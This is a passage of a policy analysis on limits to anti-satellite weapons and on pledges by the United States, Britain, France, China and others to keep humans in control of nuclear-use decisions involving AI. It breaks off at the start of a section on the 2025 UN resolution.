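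China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, addressed the same committee that day. Xinhua's *中国裁军大使呼吁防止外空军备竞赛和武器化* (2026) reports that he called the American disclosure an extremely dangerous signal and said the facts had proved that voluntary rules could not stop the weaponization of space. He wanted negotiations on the Russian and Chinese draft treaty and criticized "selective arms control" by countries that tolerate weapons in orbit. China tested its own weapon within days of the speech. According to Reuters' sources, China had launched it several months before they disclosed the test, so it was probably in orbit while Li spoke.

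### Whether voluntary rules have failed

The American pledge was meant to prevent the debris created by destructive anti-satellite missile tests, and nobody has created any that way since 2022. Li was right that no voluntary rule has kept weapons out of orbit, but the pledge was never meant to do that, so the rise of orbital weapons is little evidence of whether it works.

Russia's promise not to be the first to place weapons in space is a better test of his claim, because it does concern weapons in space. The United States never joined it, so it could not have restrained the American program. The pledge failed to spread, and a treaty would have the same weakness if the United States refused to sign, as it has refused to support the Russian and Chinese draft since 2008.

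A legally binding ban has not removed the danger either. The Outer Space Treaty, to which Russia is a party, bans nuclear weapons in orbit. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon for use in orbit. In November 2026 German media reported, citing unnamed officials, that Russia might be about to deploy one. The German government said it took the reports seriously but did not explicitly confirm them. If the reports are accurate, the treaty is failing to restrain Russia, one of the governments that want more binding rules.

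A stronger version of Li's complaint is that a narrow pledge diverts competition into weapons it doesn't cover. Some countries that joined the pledge seem to have done this. Britain had been the only permanent member of the UN Security Council not actively pursuing anti-satellite weapons, but in 2025 it said it would look at investing in them, based on Earth and in orbit. France's new strategy allows for capabilities to "disrupt, degrade or even neutralise" those of an adversary. Germany also wants offensive capabilities and plans to spend €35 billion on military space by 2030. Canada was the first country to follow the American pledge, and in 2025 its defense minister favored joining Golden Dome.

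There is little sign, however, that the pledge caused these decisions. Raju attributes the European programs to fear of Russia and doubts about American protection. Golden Dome is a response to foreign missiles. Russia and China are also developing orbital weapons, but they never gave up direct-ascent missiles, so the pledge does not appear to have diverted them from one to the other. States were experimenting with weapons in orbit decades before 2022, and they have reasons to prefer jammers and other quiet methods with or without a pledge against missile tests.

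A narrow rule can also be worth having when competition continues outside its limits. After the 1963 test ban treaty, the superpowers kept testing nuclear weapons underground but stopped the atmospheric tests that spread fallout. Similarly, if states now compete with jammers, which leave no debris, the anti-satellite pledge will not have stopped the arms race, but its aim of preventing debris will still be met.

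The more serious gap is that the pledge doesn't cover weapons fired from orbit, which can create the same debris. The Federation of American Scientists proposes extending it to every test that creates debris. It also wants future proposals to acknowledge all past tests evenly, because the United States criticized Russia and China in 2022 without mentioning India's test or its own. The wider rule would apply to Golden Dome's interceptors if the Pentagon ever tested them against a satellite, whereas the current pledge barely restricts anything the United States is building.

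### The case for a law and for a free hand

The pledge has never become American law. On December 8, 2022, the day after the UN vote, Senator Dianne Feinstein and Representative Ted Lieu introduced resolutions supporting it. The resolutions would only have expressed an opinion, and they lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later. The Lowy Institute article found no bill in the records of the next two Congresses that would make the pledge binding.

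The article makes a good case for writing the pledge into law, because without a statute any administration can drop it. A statute would not require a deal with Russia or China, since the United States has already endorsed the rule. It would also avoid the disputes over definitions that have blocked broader agreements, because a missile that destroys an object in orbit is easy to recognize. The United States would give up little by passing it.

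The definition might be harder to write than this suggests. Congress would have to decide whether to allow a shootdown justified on safety grounds, like the one in 2008, and a future president could use that exception to test a weapon. But lawmakers could limit the exception, for example by requiring the president to certify the danger in advance.

Pentagon officials have argued for freedom of action in general terms. In written testimony to Congress in May 2025, one official mentioned the debris from Russia's test and then warned against "unworkable and disingenuous treaties or standards that constrain our freedom of action." The official seems to have been objecting mainly to agreements that rivals would exploit, and not necessarily to a domestic law. According to the Secure World Foundation, the Pentagon strongly supported the pledge in 2022. In January 2024 General Chance Saltzman, then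 the head of the Space Force, warned that destructive conflict in orbit would endanger satellites his own side needed.

A military planner could still object to a statute because a weapon that nobody may ever test fully is hard to trust, and because a future president might want to be able to test again after an unexpected Russian or Chinese advance. The first objection is weak if missile defense tests provide most of the same information, as the Federation of American Scientists maintains. The second is stronger, because nobody can rule out such an advance, but Congress could make the ban conditional on Russian and Chinese restraint, much as it did with Soviet restraint in 1985.

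It is unclear why Congress has not acted. The Lowy Institute article considers three possibilities: the Pentagon wants a free hand, Congress forgot, or the White House prefers a promise it can abandon. Its author thinks the record fits the last two equally well, since no bill has been filed for anyone to oppose. The 2025 testimony gives some support to the idea that the Pentagon wants a free hand, but the department does not seem to have commented publicly on a statute.

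Writing the pledge into law would matter most if the Pentagon wanted a test that the pledge forbids. Golden Dome could lead to this, because the program will probably improve ground- and sea-based interceptors, including the SM-3. If officials then asked to fire one at a satellite, the president could approve the test alone under the present pledge, but would have to persuade Congress first if the ban were law.

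## American, British and French statements on human control of nuclear use

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France each pledged that humans, not AI, would make or control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Outsiders can't check these pledges as they can a halt to missile tests, so the best public evidence about them is their wording and how it has changed since.

The U.S. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had already recommended in January 2021 that key states affirm that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

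### What the three governments promised in 2022

Britain made the first statement, in its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022. It promised to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems" and encouraged other nuclear states to make a similar commitment.

France, the United Kingdom and the United States then made a joint promise in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a working paper dated July 29, 2022, for that August's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). France seems to have issued no separate text, so the joint paper is the French position. In October the U.S. Department of Defense published an American version in its *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*.

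| Text | Wording | Warning and advice | The decision | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Not mentioned | Under human political control | Probably covered |
| Joint paper, July 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | Covered if "critical" | Assumed to be human | Covered if "critical" |
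| United States, October 2022 | For "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use, a human "in the loop" | Covered if "critical" | Made by the president | Covered if "critical" |

The phrase "in the loop" comes from policy on autonomous weapons. Under a definition the Pentagon adopted in 2012, a human is in the loop if the weapon cannot engage a target until an operator has selected it and authorized the attack. A human "on the loop" can stop the weapon, but it can act without their input. Applied to nuclear command, the American wording means that a person must approve each critical step, but they need only approve what a computer recommends.

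"Control" is more demanding than "involvement", because someone who has no real chance to reject a recommendation hardly controls the outcome. In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), the UK government said that human involvement in military AI generally occurs throughout a system's life, whenever qualified people use their judgment to direct or limit what the system does. By that definition, an engineer who set the limits of a warning system years before a crisis was involved in its operation. The joint paper also promises control, which the engineer's work alone would not provide.

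The pledge's scope depends on the words "informing and executing." Suppose a satellite detects heat from several rocket engines. Software classifies the signal, officers judge whether it is an attack, and advisers brief the president and present options. If the president orders a strike, staff authenticate and transmit the order, and crews launch the weapons. "Informing" covers everything up to the briefing, and "executing" covers everything after the decision.

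The word "critical" narrows the pledge further. Software that discards thousands of false signals before any officer sees them seems critical, because discarding a real one could mislead the president. But a government could argue that only the officers' final assessment is critical and leave the sorting to a machine. The same doubt applies to military options. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, warns that leaders with little time might have to choose from a menu of strikes devised by algorithms. If an officer approved the menu and the president made the choice, the American government could say it had kept its pledge.

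The British sentence doesn't clearly cover warning or advice, since a prime minister can have full political control of the weapons and still rely on bad information. According to evidence given to a House of Lords committee, control over use does not remove the need to protect the information used to decide on it.

The joint paper covers the steps before and after a decision on nuclear use, but it describes the decision itself only as "sovereign," which, read literally, doesn't specify that a human makes it. Nobody seriously thinks the three governments meant to let a machine decide. The Pentagon's version names the president as the person who decides. The sentence that Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on in Lima in 2024 covers only the decision, not the steps before and after it.

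The Pentagon put its promise of human control at the end of a paragraph about accidental and unauthorized launches. It also said there that the United States can launch its weapons while under attack but does not rely on doing so, and that the most plausible scenarios would allow time for full deliberation. A president who had to decide before enemy missiles landed would have only minutes to question what the warning systems showed.

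Of the three sentences, only the British one mentions AI. The joint paper doesn't mention AI anywhere, so its promise applies equally to older kinds of automation.

### Why these states moved first

The three governments said they were describing what they already did. When the State Department proposed the same rule to other countries in 2023, a supporter quoted by DefenseScoop also said it built on existing Pentagon policy.

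The promise also left the three states free to use AI in nuclear command and control. In December 2023, the House of Lords committee recommended that the British government lead efforts to prohibit AI in these systems. The government did not take up the proposal and instead restated its 2022 promise, which allows Britain to use AI as long as humans keep political control.

Kimball quotes the head of U.S. Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, as saying in October 2024 that advanced AI would give "decision advantage." In March 2026 his successor told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help it interpret vast streams of data. Neither remark shows that the United States broke its pledge. But the pledge is a weak signal of restraint because, unlike a ban on AI in nuclear command, it required no real sacrifice. A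 government that wanted to automate much of its warning system could have made the same promise.

The third motive was probably to put pressure on Russia and China. The joint paper opens by condemning Russia's invasion of Ukraine and its "reckless nuclear actions," then lists practices the three governments consider responsible. In a statement published by the UK government to present the paper, their ministers called on Russia to back its own commitments "in words and deeds." The Pentagon complained in its review that talks with China on managing crises had made little progress, and said the world expected nuclear powers to act responsibly. Any other nuclear power would have had to either endorse a Western text or look reckless for refusing to make the same promise.

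At the conference, the governments were also addressing the countries without nuclear weapons, which make up most of the NPT's membership and want the nuclear powers to disarm. The governments could offer these countries a promise about control without giving up any warheads.

Some other nuclear powers have since made similar statements. India's foreign secretary told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that decisions about nuclear weapons would "remain under human control," according to the Arms Control Association. Russia reported to the NPT conference that human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in its nuclear forces. These statements are weak evidence that Western pressure worked, because they came almost four years after the joint paper and both governments had their own reasons to keep machines from starting a nuclear war.

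### In and out of wider agreements

On February 16, 2023, at a conference in The Hague, the State Department released a political declaration on military AI, a set of legally nonbinding guidelines that it hoped other countries would endorse. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* called the nuclear guideline a "cardinal proposal." The guideline repeated the joint paper's promise almost word for word, but with "States should" in place of "we will," which made it a recommendation to every state.

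On November 1, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed the declaration. By then the drafters had removed the nuclear guideline. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) reprints the final text with a commentary on each paragraph. The declaration's ten measures cover areas such as legal reviews, training and testing, and none mentions nuclear weapons.

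Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser, had helped develop the declaration, but the commentary doesn't discuss the missing guideline. Kimball notes its removal without giving a reason, and the US government does not seem to have explained it publicly.

The guideline may have discouraged some of the countries the United States wanted to recruit. Few of them had nuclear weapons, and a government that favors disarmament might not want to endorse rules for how others should use them. The guideline also fitted poorly with the rest of the declaration, which was meant to apply to all military AI. One surviving measure is that senior officials should oversee "high-consequence applications," which could include nuclear command, but oversight is a weaker requirement than human control.

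The sentence returned in September 2024, when about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a *Blueprint for Action* on military AI at a second conference, in Seoul. REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, the published text, introduces the sentence with the words "it is especially crucial" and adds a clause at the end, "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons." The addition suggests that some governments had worried about seeming to accept nuclear weapons, which would also help explain why the sentence was removed in 2023.

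The blueprint gave the formula many more supporters but required less of them. Three governments had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear use. In Seoul, 60 agreed that this control was crucial but did not specify who would maintain it. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that the document was not legally binding, but the headline was misleading because the blueprint bans nothing. RSIS (2025), a research school in Singapore, still counted the nuclear sentence among the three points most likely to help norms on military AI develop.

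Besides the three original states, Pakistan is the only nuclear-armed country that the Arms Control Association lists among the blueprint's 60 endorsers. Pakistan has also said it supports human control and has urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse the principle.

A third conference met in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed its declaration, and this time the United States stayed out along with China, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The declaration covered military AI in general, so the United States did not reject human control over nuclear weapons by refusing to sign. But it had stopped promoting the kind of agreement it had used to spread that idea. Kimball writes that American diplomacy on these principles has stalled under President Donald Trump.

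### American rules and laws

The strictest American text was a framework for the government's own agencies, which Biden's National Security Council published to accompany his October 24, 2024 memorandum on AI and national security. It forbade agencies to use AI to "remove a human 'in the loop'" for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear use. According to *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang 2024), agencies could seek yearly waivers from some of the other rules, but not from this one.

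An official who wanted to buy a system that broke this rule would have had to get the framework changed first, which makes the framework a better safeguard than a statement to foreign governments. But a president can revoke such a framework without asking Congress, and this one left agencies with the same uncertainty about which actions are critical.

It is unclear whether the framework still applies. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, as his party had promised during the 2024 campaign. That order was issued a year before the memorandum, and revoking it did not automatically cancel the framework.

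Congress also addressed the issue in section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which became law in December 2024. The section states that under American policy, AI should not undermine the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. The word "positive" implies that someone must act before an order can go forward, so it would not be enough for an officer to watch an automated launch without objecting.

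In other respects the law is weaker than the framework. It covers how a decision is carried out but not the information used to make it, so it doesn't apply to AI in early warning or in preparing options. The sentence also uses "should" and states a policy rather than banning a particular system or denying it funding, unlike the 1985 and 1992 laws that halted weapons tests.

A president who wanted to abandon the policy would still have to justify departing from a principle that Congress had written into law, though this political obstacle would perhaps be small if the change were secret. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) lists several proposals in the defense bills for fiscal year 2027 that would have the Pentagon provide reports and briefings on arms control and nuclear risks. None of these proposals deals specifically with AI.

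Inspection from inside the government could do more than another statement of principle. In the defense act for fiscal year 2022, Congress ordered an independent review of the safety, security and reliability of American nuclear weapons, their command systems and the sensors that warn of attack. Unlike foreign governments, reviewers with access to secret systems could find out where software has taken over a human task.

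### British and French practice

Britain's promise has survived a change of government. The Conservatives made it in 2022, and Labour ministers have repeated it almost word for word since taking office in July 2024. According to UK Defence Journal's *Britain confirms AI will not be given access to nukes*, Lord Coaker, a defence minister, repeated it when asked about AI in nuclear systems and added that research on the risks was under way.

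Parliament can do little to check the pledge. Langford, in *MoD clarifies AI use in nuclear operations*, reports that the opposition politician James Cartlidge asked whether AI had supported routine nuclear operations or informed nuclear policy. The minister Luke Pollard repeated the pledge and declined to go into detail, saying this would harm the effectiveness of the armed forces. Some secrecy is reasonable, because describing the software could help an attacker. But Pollard could presumably have said whether AI has any role in warning or planning without revealing how it works.

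France has published less than Britain. It cited the 2022 joint promise in its national report for the 2026 NPT conference, in a section on control of nuclear weapons and decisions to use them. The promise is therefore still French policy, but France has not publicly explained how the promise applies to AI.

The European Leadership Network (2025) considers France a good example of strong nuclear safety and security. It recommends that France be more open about its safeguards at NPT meetings, that Britain give more information to Parliament and the public, and that both write another joint paper on the subject with the United States. That paper could describe the steps at which a person must act. In December 2025 all three countries declined to support a UN resolution on AI in nuclear command. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) make this point about the nuclear powers generally in *Global Governance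 of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*.

### The American position since January 2025

The Trump administration renewed the pledge in May 2026, in its national report to the NPT conference. It promised to retain "a human 'in the loop' for informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or end nuclear use. The report omitted the words "actions critical to," which had appeared in the joint paper, the 2022 review and the 2024 framework.

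The new wording is broader than the old if it requires a human to take part in everything that informs the president, critical or not, but narrower if one person anywhere in the process is enough, since the promise no longer applies to each action separately. The administration has apparently not explained the change, which may be only editorial. But the 2026 version would make it easier for a Pentagon lawyer to approve a highly automated warning system.

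The 2022 review is no longer the latest account of American policy. In a statement to the conference, the U.S. government named its 2026 defense and security strategies as its most recent publications on nuclear policy. The renewed promise appears in the less prominent national report, but it comes from the current administration, so it is better evidence of American policy than any text from the Biden administration.

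The three governments also said in the joint paper that they would maintain their moratoria on nuclear explosions and were committed to bringing the test ban treaty into force. Britain and France have kept to this, but the United States has since opposed the treaty at the UN and said it would test again. The United States evidently did not feel bound by the joint paper as a whole, so the human-control promise has probably survived because it still suits the administration.

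That could change if American nuclear plans do. The Arms Control Association (2026) reported in August that the Pentagon was revising its guidance on nuclear use to emphasize tactical weapons and limited strikes. If the new plans require the president to choose among many small options during a fast-moving battle, commanders will have a stronger reason to let AI sort the intelligence and draft the options. The pledge would then restrict something the military wanted, especially if officials still read it as covering every critical action that informs a decision.

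## The 2024 US–China statement and what followed

Shortly before Presidents Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, on November 15, 2023, the South China Morning Post reported that they were about to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons and in the control of nuclear warheads. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* reports that American specialists doubted this because neither government had shown any sign of accepting a binding limit on its military AI. The specialists thought a looser promise about nuclear command was possible. Joe Wang, a former National Security Council staff member, called it "the lowest-hanging fruit" and said that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree."

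The summit produced only a plan for experts from both countries to discuss the risks of AI. The United States had already dropped the nuclear guideline from its declaration on military AI. On November 13, Bonnie Jenkins, a senior State Department arms control official, explained that many governments had welcomed the guideline but thought the subject needed much more discussion, and that the department did not want it to become a "stumbling block" for states that might otherwise endorse the declaration.

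### From Geneva to Lima

The experts met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Twelve days earlier Paul Dean, another State Department official, had publicly urged China and Russia to match the American, British and French promise of human control over nuclear weapons. The talks did not produce a nuclear statement. Afterward the Americans said they had raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. In July, China suspended separate arms control talks to protest American weapons sales to Taiwan.

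In September, China declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint, which repeated the Western formula on nuclear use. At the first conference in the series, in The Hague in 2023, it had endorsed a more general call to action that had no sentence on nuclear use. This suggests that the nuclear sentence was one reason China declined, though the blueprint also contained much else that Beijing might have disliked.

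Two months later, in Lima, Xi agreed to a similar sentence. In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the leaders had agreed on the need for human control and that the American readout would reflect this. The published sentences are so alike that officials had almost certainly settled the wording together.

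Some news outlets overstated the agreement. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* is right that both governments wanted humans to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but neither ruled out using AI elsewhere in its nuclear forces, such as to detect missiles, assess damage or draft options for a strike.

### The two readouts compared

The passages on AI differ more than the nuclear sentence does.

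| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | "address the risks of AI systems, improve AI safety and international cooperation" | "enhance international cooperation" |
| Nuclear weapons | "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | "stressed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
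| Other military AI | Weigh the risks and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | No equivalent |

The nuclear sentence does not mention AI in either version. It is linked to AI only because it appears in a paragraph about AI. Read alone, it would apply to any automatic launch system, however simple.

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs omitted AI risks and safety and the sentence on developing military AI responsibly from its readout. It may have been summarizing, but the omissions fit a longstanding Chinese habit. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told Breaking Defense in 2023 that China often refuses to endorse "responsible" military practices because it considers the word politically charged and vague.

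A Lowy Institute article suggested that Beijing's reluctance might explain why the nuclear sentence came at the very end of the main part of the Chinese readout. The placement is weak evidence, because the sentence belonged in the paragraph on AI, and that whole paragraph came late. Earlier press reports that Washington had been pushing an unwilling China are better evidence of reluctance.

### Why Beijing held back

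China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 that it will never use nuclear weapons first, and it wants the other nuclear powers to promise the same. In July 2024, while Washington was still seeking a statement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, China proposed that the five nuclear powers recognized by the NPT negotiate a treaty on no first use. The United States rejects a no-first-use commitment, partly because it wants to be able to defend its allies with nuclear weapons. From Beijing's point of view, Washington was offering to promise that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, while refusing to promise not to use them first.

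American officials answer that nobody can verify a no-first-use promise, so it would not reassure them in a crisis. The objection is reasonable, but it applies just as much to the 2024 statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Beijing also had reason to dislike the Western text. The 2022 joint paper had "responsible practices" in its title and opened by condemning Russia, China's closest major partner. Endorsing the promise in that form would have meant accepting a standard that three rivals had written without China.

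China has long avoided most nuclear arms talks. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) explains that China has less reason to accept limits because its arsenal is far smaller than the Russian and American ones. A promise about human control does not limit warheads, but Chinese officials may have worried that any nuclear statement would lead to demands for more.

Technology policy was a further complication, because the United States was asking China to cooperate on AI while blocking its purchases of the most advanced chips. Xi complained about these export controls in his opening remarks in Lima, as NHPR reported. China argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

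China's objections seem to have been diplomatic, and none of them implies that it wanted machines to decide on nuclear use. In a 2021 position paper, which Lonergan quotes, China warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and damage the global strategic balance. Its reluctance is therefore not a sign that the promise required a military sacrifice.

Neither government has published a record of why Xi agreed in November 2024, but the Lima text avoided several of Beijing's objections. It contained no criticism of Russia, and its nuclear sentence did not include the word "responsible." It was also narrower than the Seoul text, covering only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it did not apply to any Chinese plans to use AI for early warning.

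The setting suited Beijing better too. Xi told Biden that the two countries should treat each other as equals, and issuing the same sentence together presented them that way. Earlier that year, each had co-sponsored the other's UN resolution on AI. *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024) described Xi as having met Biden "upon request," which made China look like the side doing a favor.

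Timing may also have helped, since Biden had two months left in office and Xi said in Lima that he was ready to work with the incoming administration. A modest concession would have shown Donald Trump's advisers that China was willing to make agreements. But this is speculation, and the narrower text is the more convincing explanation because it removed objections China is known to have had.

### Trump and Xi in 2026

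The Trump administration unilaterally renewed the American pledge in May 2026, in its report to the NPT conference. Trump and Xi have apparently not repeated the Lima statement together, though AP counted their meeting in Shenzhen that November as their third substantial one of the year.

After their September summit in Washington, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. At an earlier meeting in New York between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, American officials had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which match almost clause for clause except in what they call the technology. The White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence,"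 and China's State Council used "AI." The White House had said that both sides agreed to the new term, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

The statement that "AI must be kept under human control" comes from a separate Chinese readout of the meeting and apparently has no counterpart in the American fact sheet. It is also a familiar Chinese position. In June, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in Geneva that weapons should remain under human control. Xi repeated the general point in Shenzhen, while Trump opposed global rules on AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The September statement is therefore weak evidence that Trump and Xi had renewed the agreement on nuclear use.

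The dialogue and the channel do not restrain either country. Lonergan points out that they have no means of enforcement or verification and would not change the balance of AI power. Berkowitz adds that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report.

Bessent told an American audience in early November that the dialogue now existed and that the two countries were setting up the channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The governments had scheduled an exchange for that month but do not seem to have published an account of one, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials discussed nuclear use. One small reason to doubt that they did is that the leading American voice on the dialogue has been Bessent, who as treasury secretary has no role in nuclear command, although China handles AI partly through its Foreign Ministry's arms control department.

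On November 19 Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, The Korea Times reported. Bessent went further the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions."

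A nuclear strike would be a major military action, so the new understanding, as Bessent described it, covers the Lima promise and much more. But he didn't mention nuclear weapons, and his wording is looser. In Lima the presidents agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent described AI making a decision with a human "involved," which could mean no more than an officer watching. He also switched between "any" military decision and "major" ones, which would mean very different rules for a drone pilot.

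Bessent was speaking on television about a private conversation, and the two governments have not issued a joint text. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Until Beijing confirms the understanding in similar terms, it is better treated as an American claim than as a pair of reciprocal pledges.

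Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also had a chance to extend the Lima sentence to Russia, which had already described its own practice in similar terms. Their joint declaration, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has only four points. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought," but the declaration does not mention AI or human control.

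Presidents Trump and Xi could return to the subject soon. They agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability," according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), though Xi seems to use that phrase for the relationship as a whole. They expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The other nuclear-armed states

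Russia's report to the NPT conference describes a decisive human role as its current practice but does not commit Russia to keeping it. Russia has argued for years in UN talks on autonomous weapons that each state should choose its own form of human control, so it is unlikely to accept a detailed common rule.

Russia also has to explain Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union deployed in the 1980s to allow retaliation after an attack had killed the country's leaders. Its designers considered a fully automatic version, but by most accounts the military kept a crew in a bunker to make the final decision to launch. Russia could therefore truthfully say that humans play a decisive part, although the crew would base its decision mostly on sensor data and the loss of communications.

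India's promise of human control in February 2026 required little change. Its 2003 doctrine already allows only civilian political leaders to authorize a nuclear strike, and only in retaliation. India has accepted the principle in its own words but did not endorse the Seoul blueprint, which others drafted.

Pakistan, which endorsed the blueprint, has more to worry about than most nuclear-armed states because missiles from India could arrive within minutes. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, and Pakistani officers had to judge quickly what it was. An Indian promise of human control might reassure Pakistan that software would not start a nuclear exchange after another such accident, though it would not have prevented the 2022 launch. Pakistan rejects no first use, so its government clearly separates that promise from a promise of human control.

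Israel does not seem to have made any such pledge. Making one would be awkward because Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, so it can't easily describe how it would decide to use them. It could support the principle for all states without referring to itself, much as it votes for resolutions supporting the nuclear test ban treaty.

North Korea has no known pledge either. A September 2022 law gives its leader, Kim Jong Un, full power over nuclear decisions, but it also provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. This probably refers to orders that Kim would give officers in advance, since the aim is to deter anyone from trying to kill him. But the law does not rule out a machine launching the strike, and Pyongyang gains some deterrence from leaving its enemies unsure.

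Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons in some form. A far smaller share of the states that have destroyed satellites have renounced anti-satellite missile tests. The difference probably has more to do with how much states must give up than with how persuasive the first three governments were. Renouncing tests means giving up something that militaries have done, whereas no government is known to want a machine to choose nuclear war.

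### Proposals for going further

Shortly before the September summit, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed additions to the Lima sentence. Both had taken part in a dialogue on AI that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. AsiaOne describes the situation that worried them, in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network and the government under attack has minutes to decide whether its rival ordered the interference.

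Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang similarly proposed that AI should never attack nuclear command systems autonomously or decide on its own to use nuclear weapons. He also wanted protections for energy, finance and health care.

A rule about cyberattacks would constrain both militaries more than the Lima statement does. Neither government has much use for a machine that starts a nuclear war, but speed is an advantage in cyber operations, and commanders might want software that attacks as soon as it finds an opening. Violations would also be hard to prove because, as Sisson acknowledged, the victim might not be able to tell whether an attack was deliberate, accidental or the work of a compromised system.

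Jiang also asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control," so that the two countries could not use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. In talks on autonomous weapons, Breaking Defense reported, China has tended to apply the term only to systems that operate without any human oversight and that nobody can shut off. That let it support a ban that would have covered almost no weapon a military might build. If Beijing interpreted the Lima sentence in the same way, a launch system with an off switch might count as being under human control.

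Jiang's third idea was a military hotline for AI incidents. If one country's defensive software reacted to suspicious activity and the other mistook the reaction for an attack, the first could call to explain that the operation was accidental or still under investigation. The channel announced in September resembles this, but it is unclear whether the two militaries will run it, and neither government has endorsed the experts' proposals.

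Experience with the existing hotline is discouraging. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University noted that Chinese officials refused American calls in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak, she wrote, until top leaders have agreed on a response, which can take days. Jiang's hotline would need to work in such cases, when China has something to explain. A standard message that junior officers could send without approval might help, but only if Beijing trusted them to use it.

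### Whether the sentence restrained anyone

The harshest criticism of the Lima sentence is that it committed both countries only to avoid something neither had planned to do. Wang's remark about the craziest dictator implies this, and Downs and colleagues would call such an agreement shallow. The United States had already described human control as its long-standing policy. China had traditionally kept most of its warheads apart from their missiles and planned to retaliate only after an attack, which gave its leaders time to make the decision themselves.

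China resisted the sentence for a year, and the United States had to remove a similar line from its own declaration. Supporters can cite this as evidence that the sentence was not empty. But the resistance was mostly about who wrote the text and what it might lead to. It shows that Xi made a diplomatic concession, which has some value, but not that China gave up a military option.

According to the Lowy Institute article, Sullivan called the agreement a starting point, which is the best argument for it. Each government can now cite the other's words when it asks for a definition or a briefing on safeguards. AsiaOne quotes Lora Saalman of SIPRI, who considered the sentence an important point of agreement but saw signs that both countries were building AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

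China's plans may eventually make the promise harder to keep. The Pentagon says that China is building the satellites, radars and alert forces it would need to launch missiles on warning of an attack, before enemy warheads land. A Chinese leader would then have minutes to decide instead of hours or days, and officers would have a stronger reason to let software judge the warning and prepare the response. The Lima sentence would allow this as long as a person still made the final decision.

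## The 2025 UN vote on AI in nuclear command and what human control leaves undefined

On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly passed Resolution 80/23, its first on AI in nuclear command and control. The resolution demanded that humans keep control of these systems. The United States, Britain and France had already made similar promises, but all three voted against it.

### What the Assembly asked for

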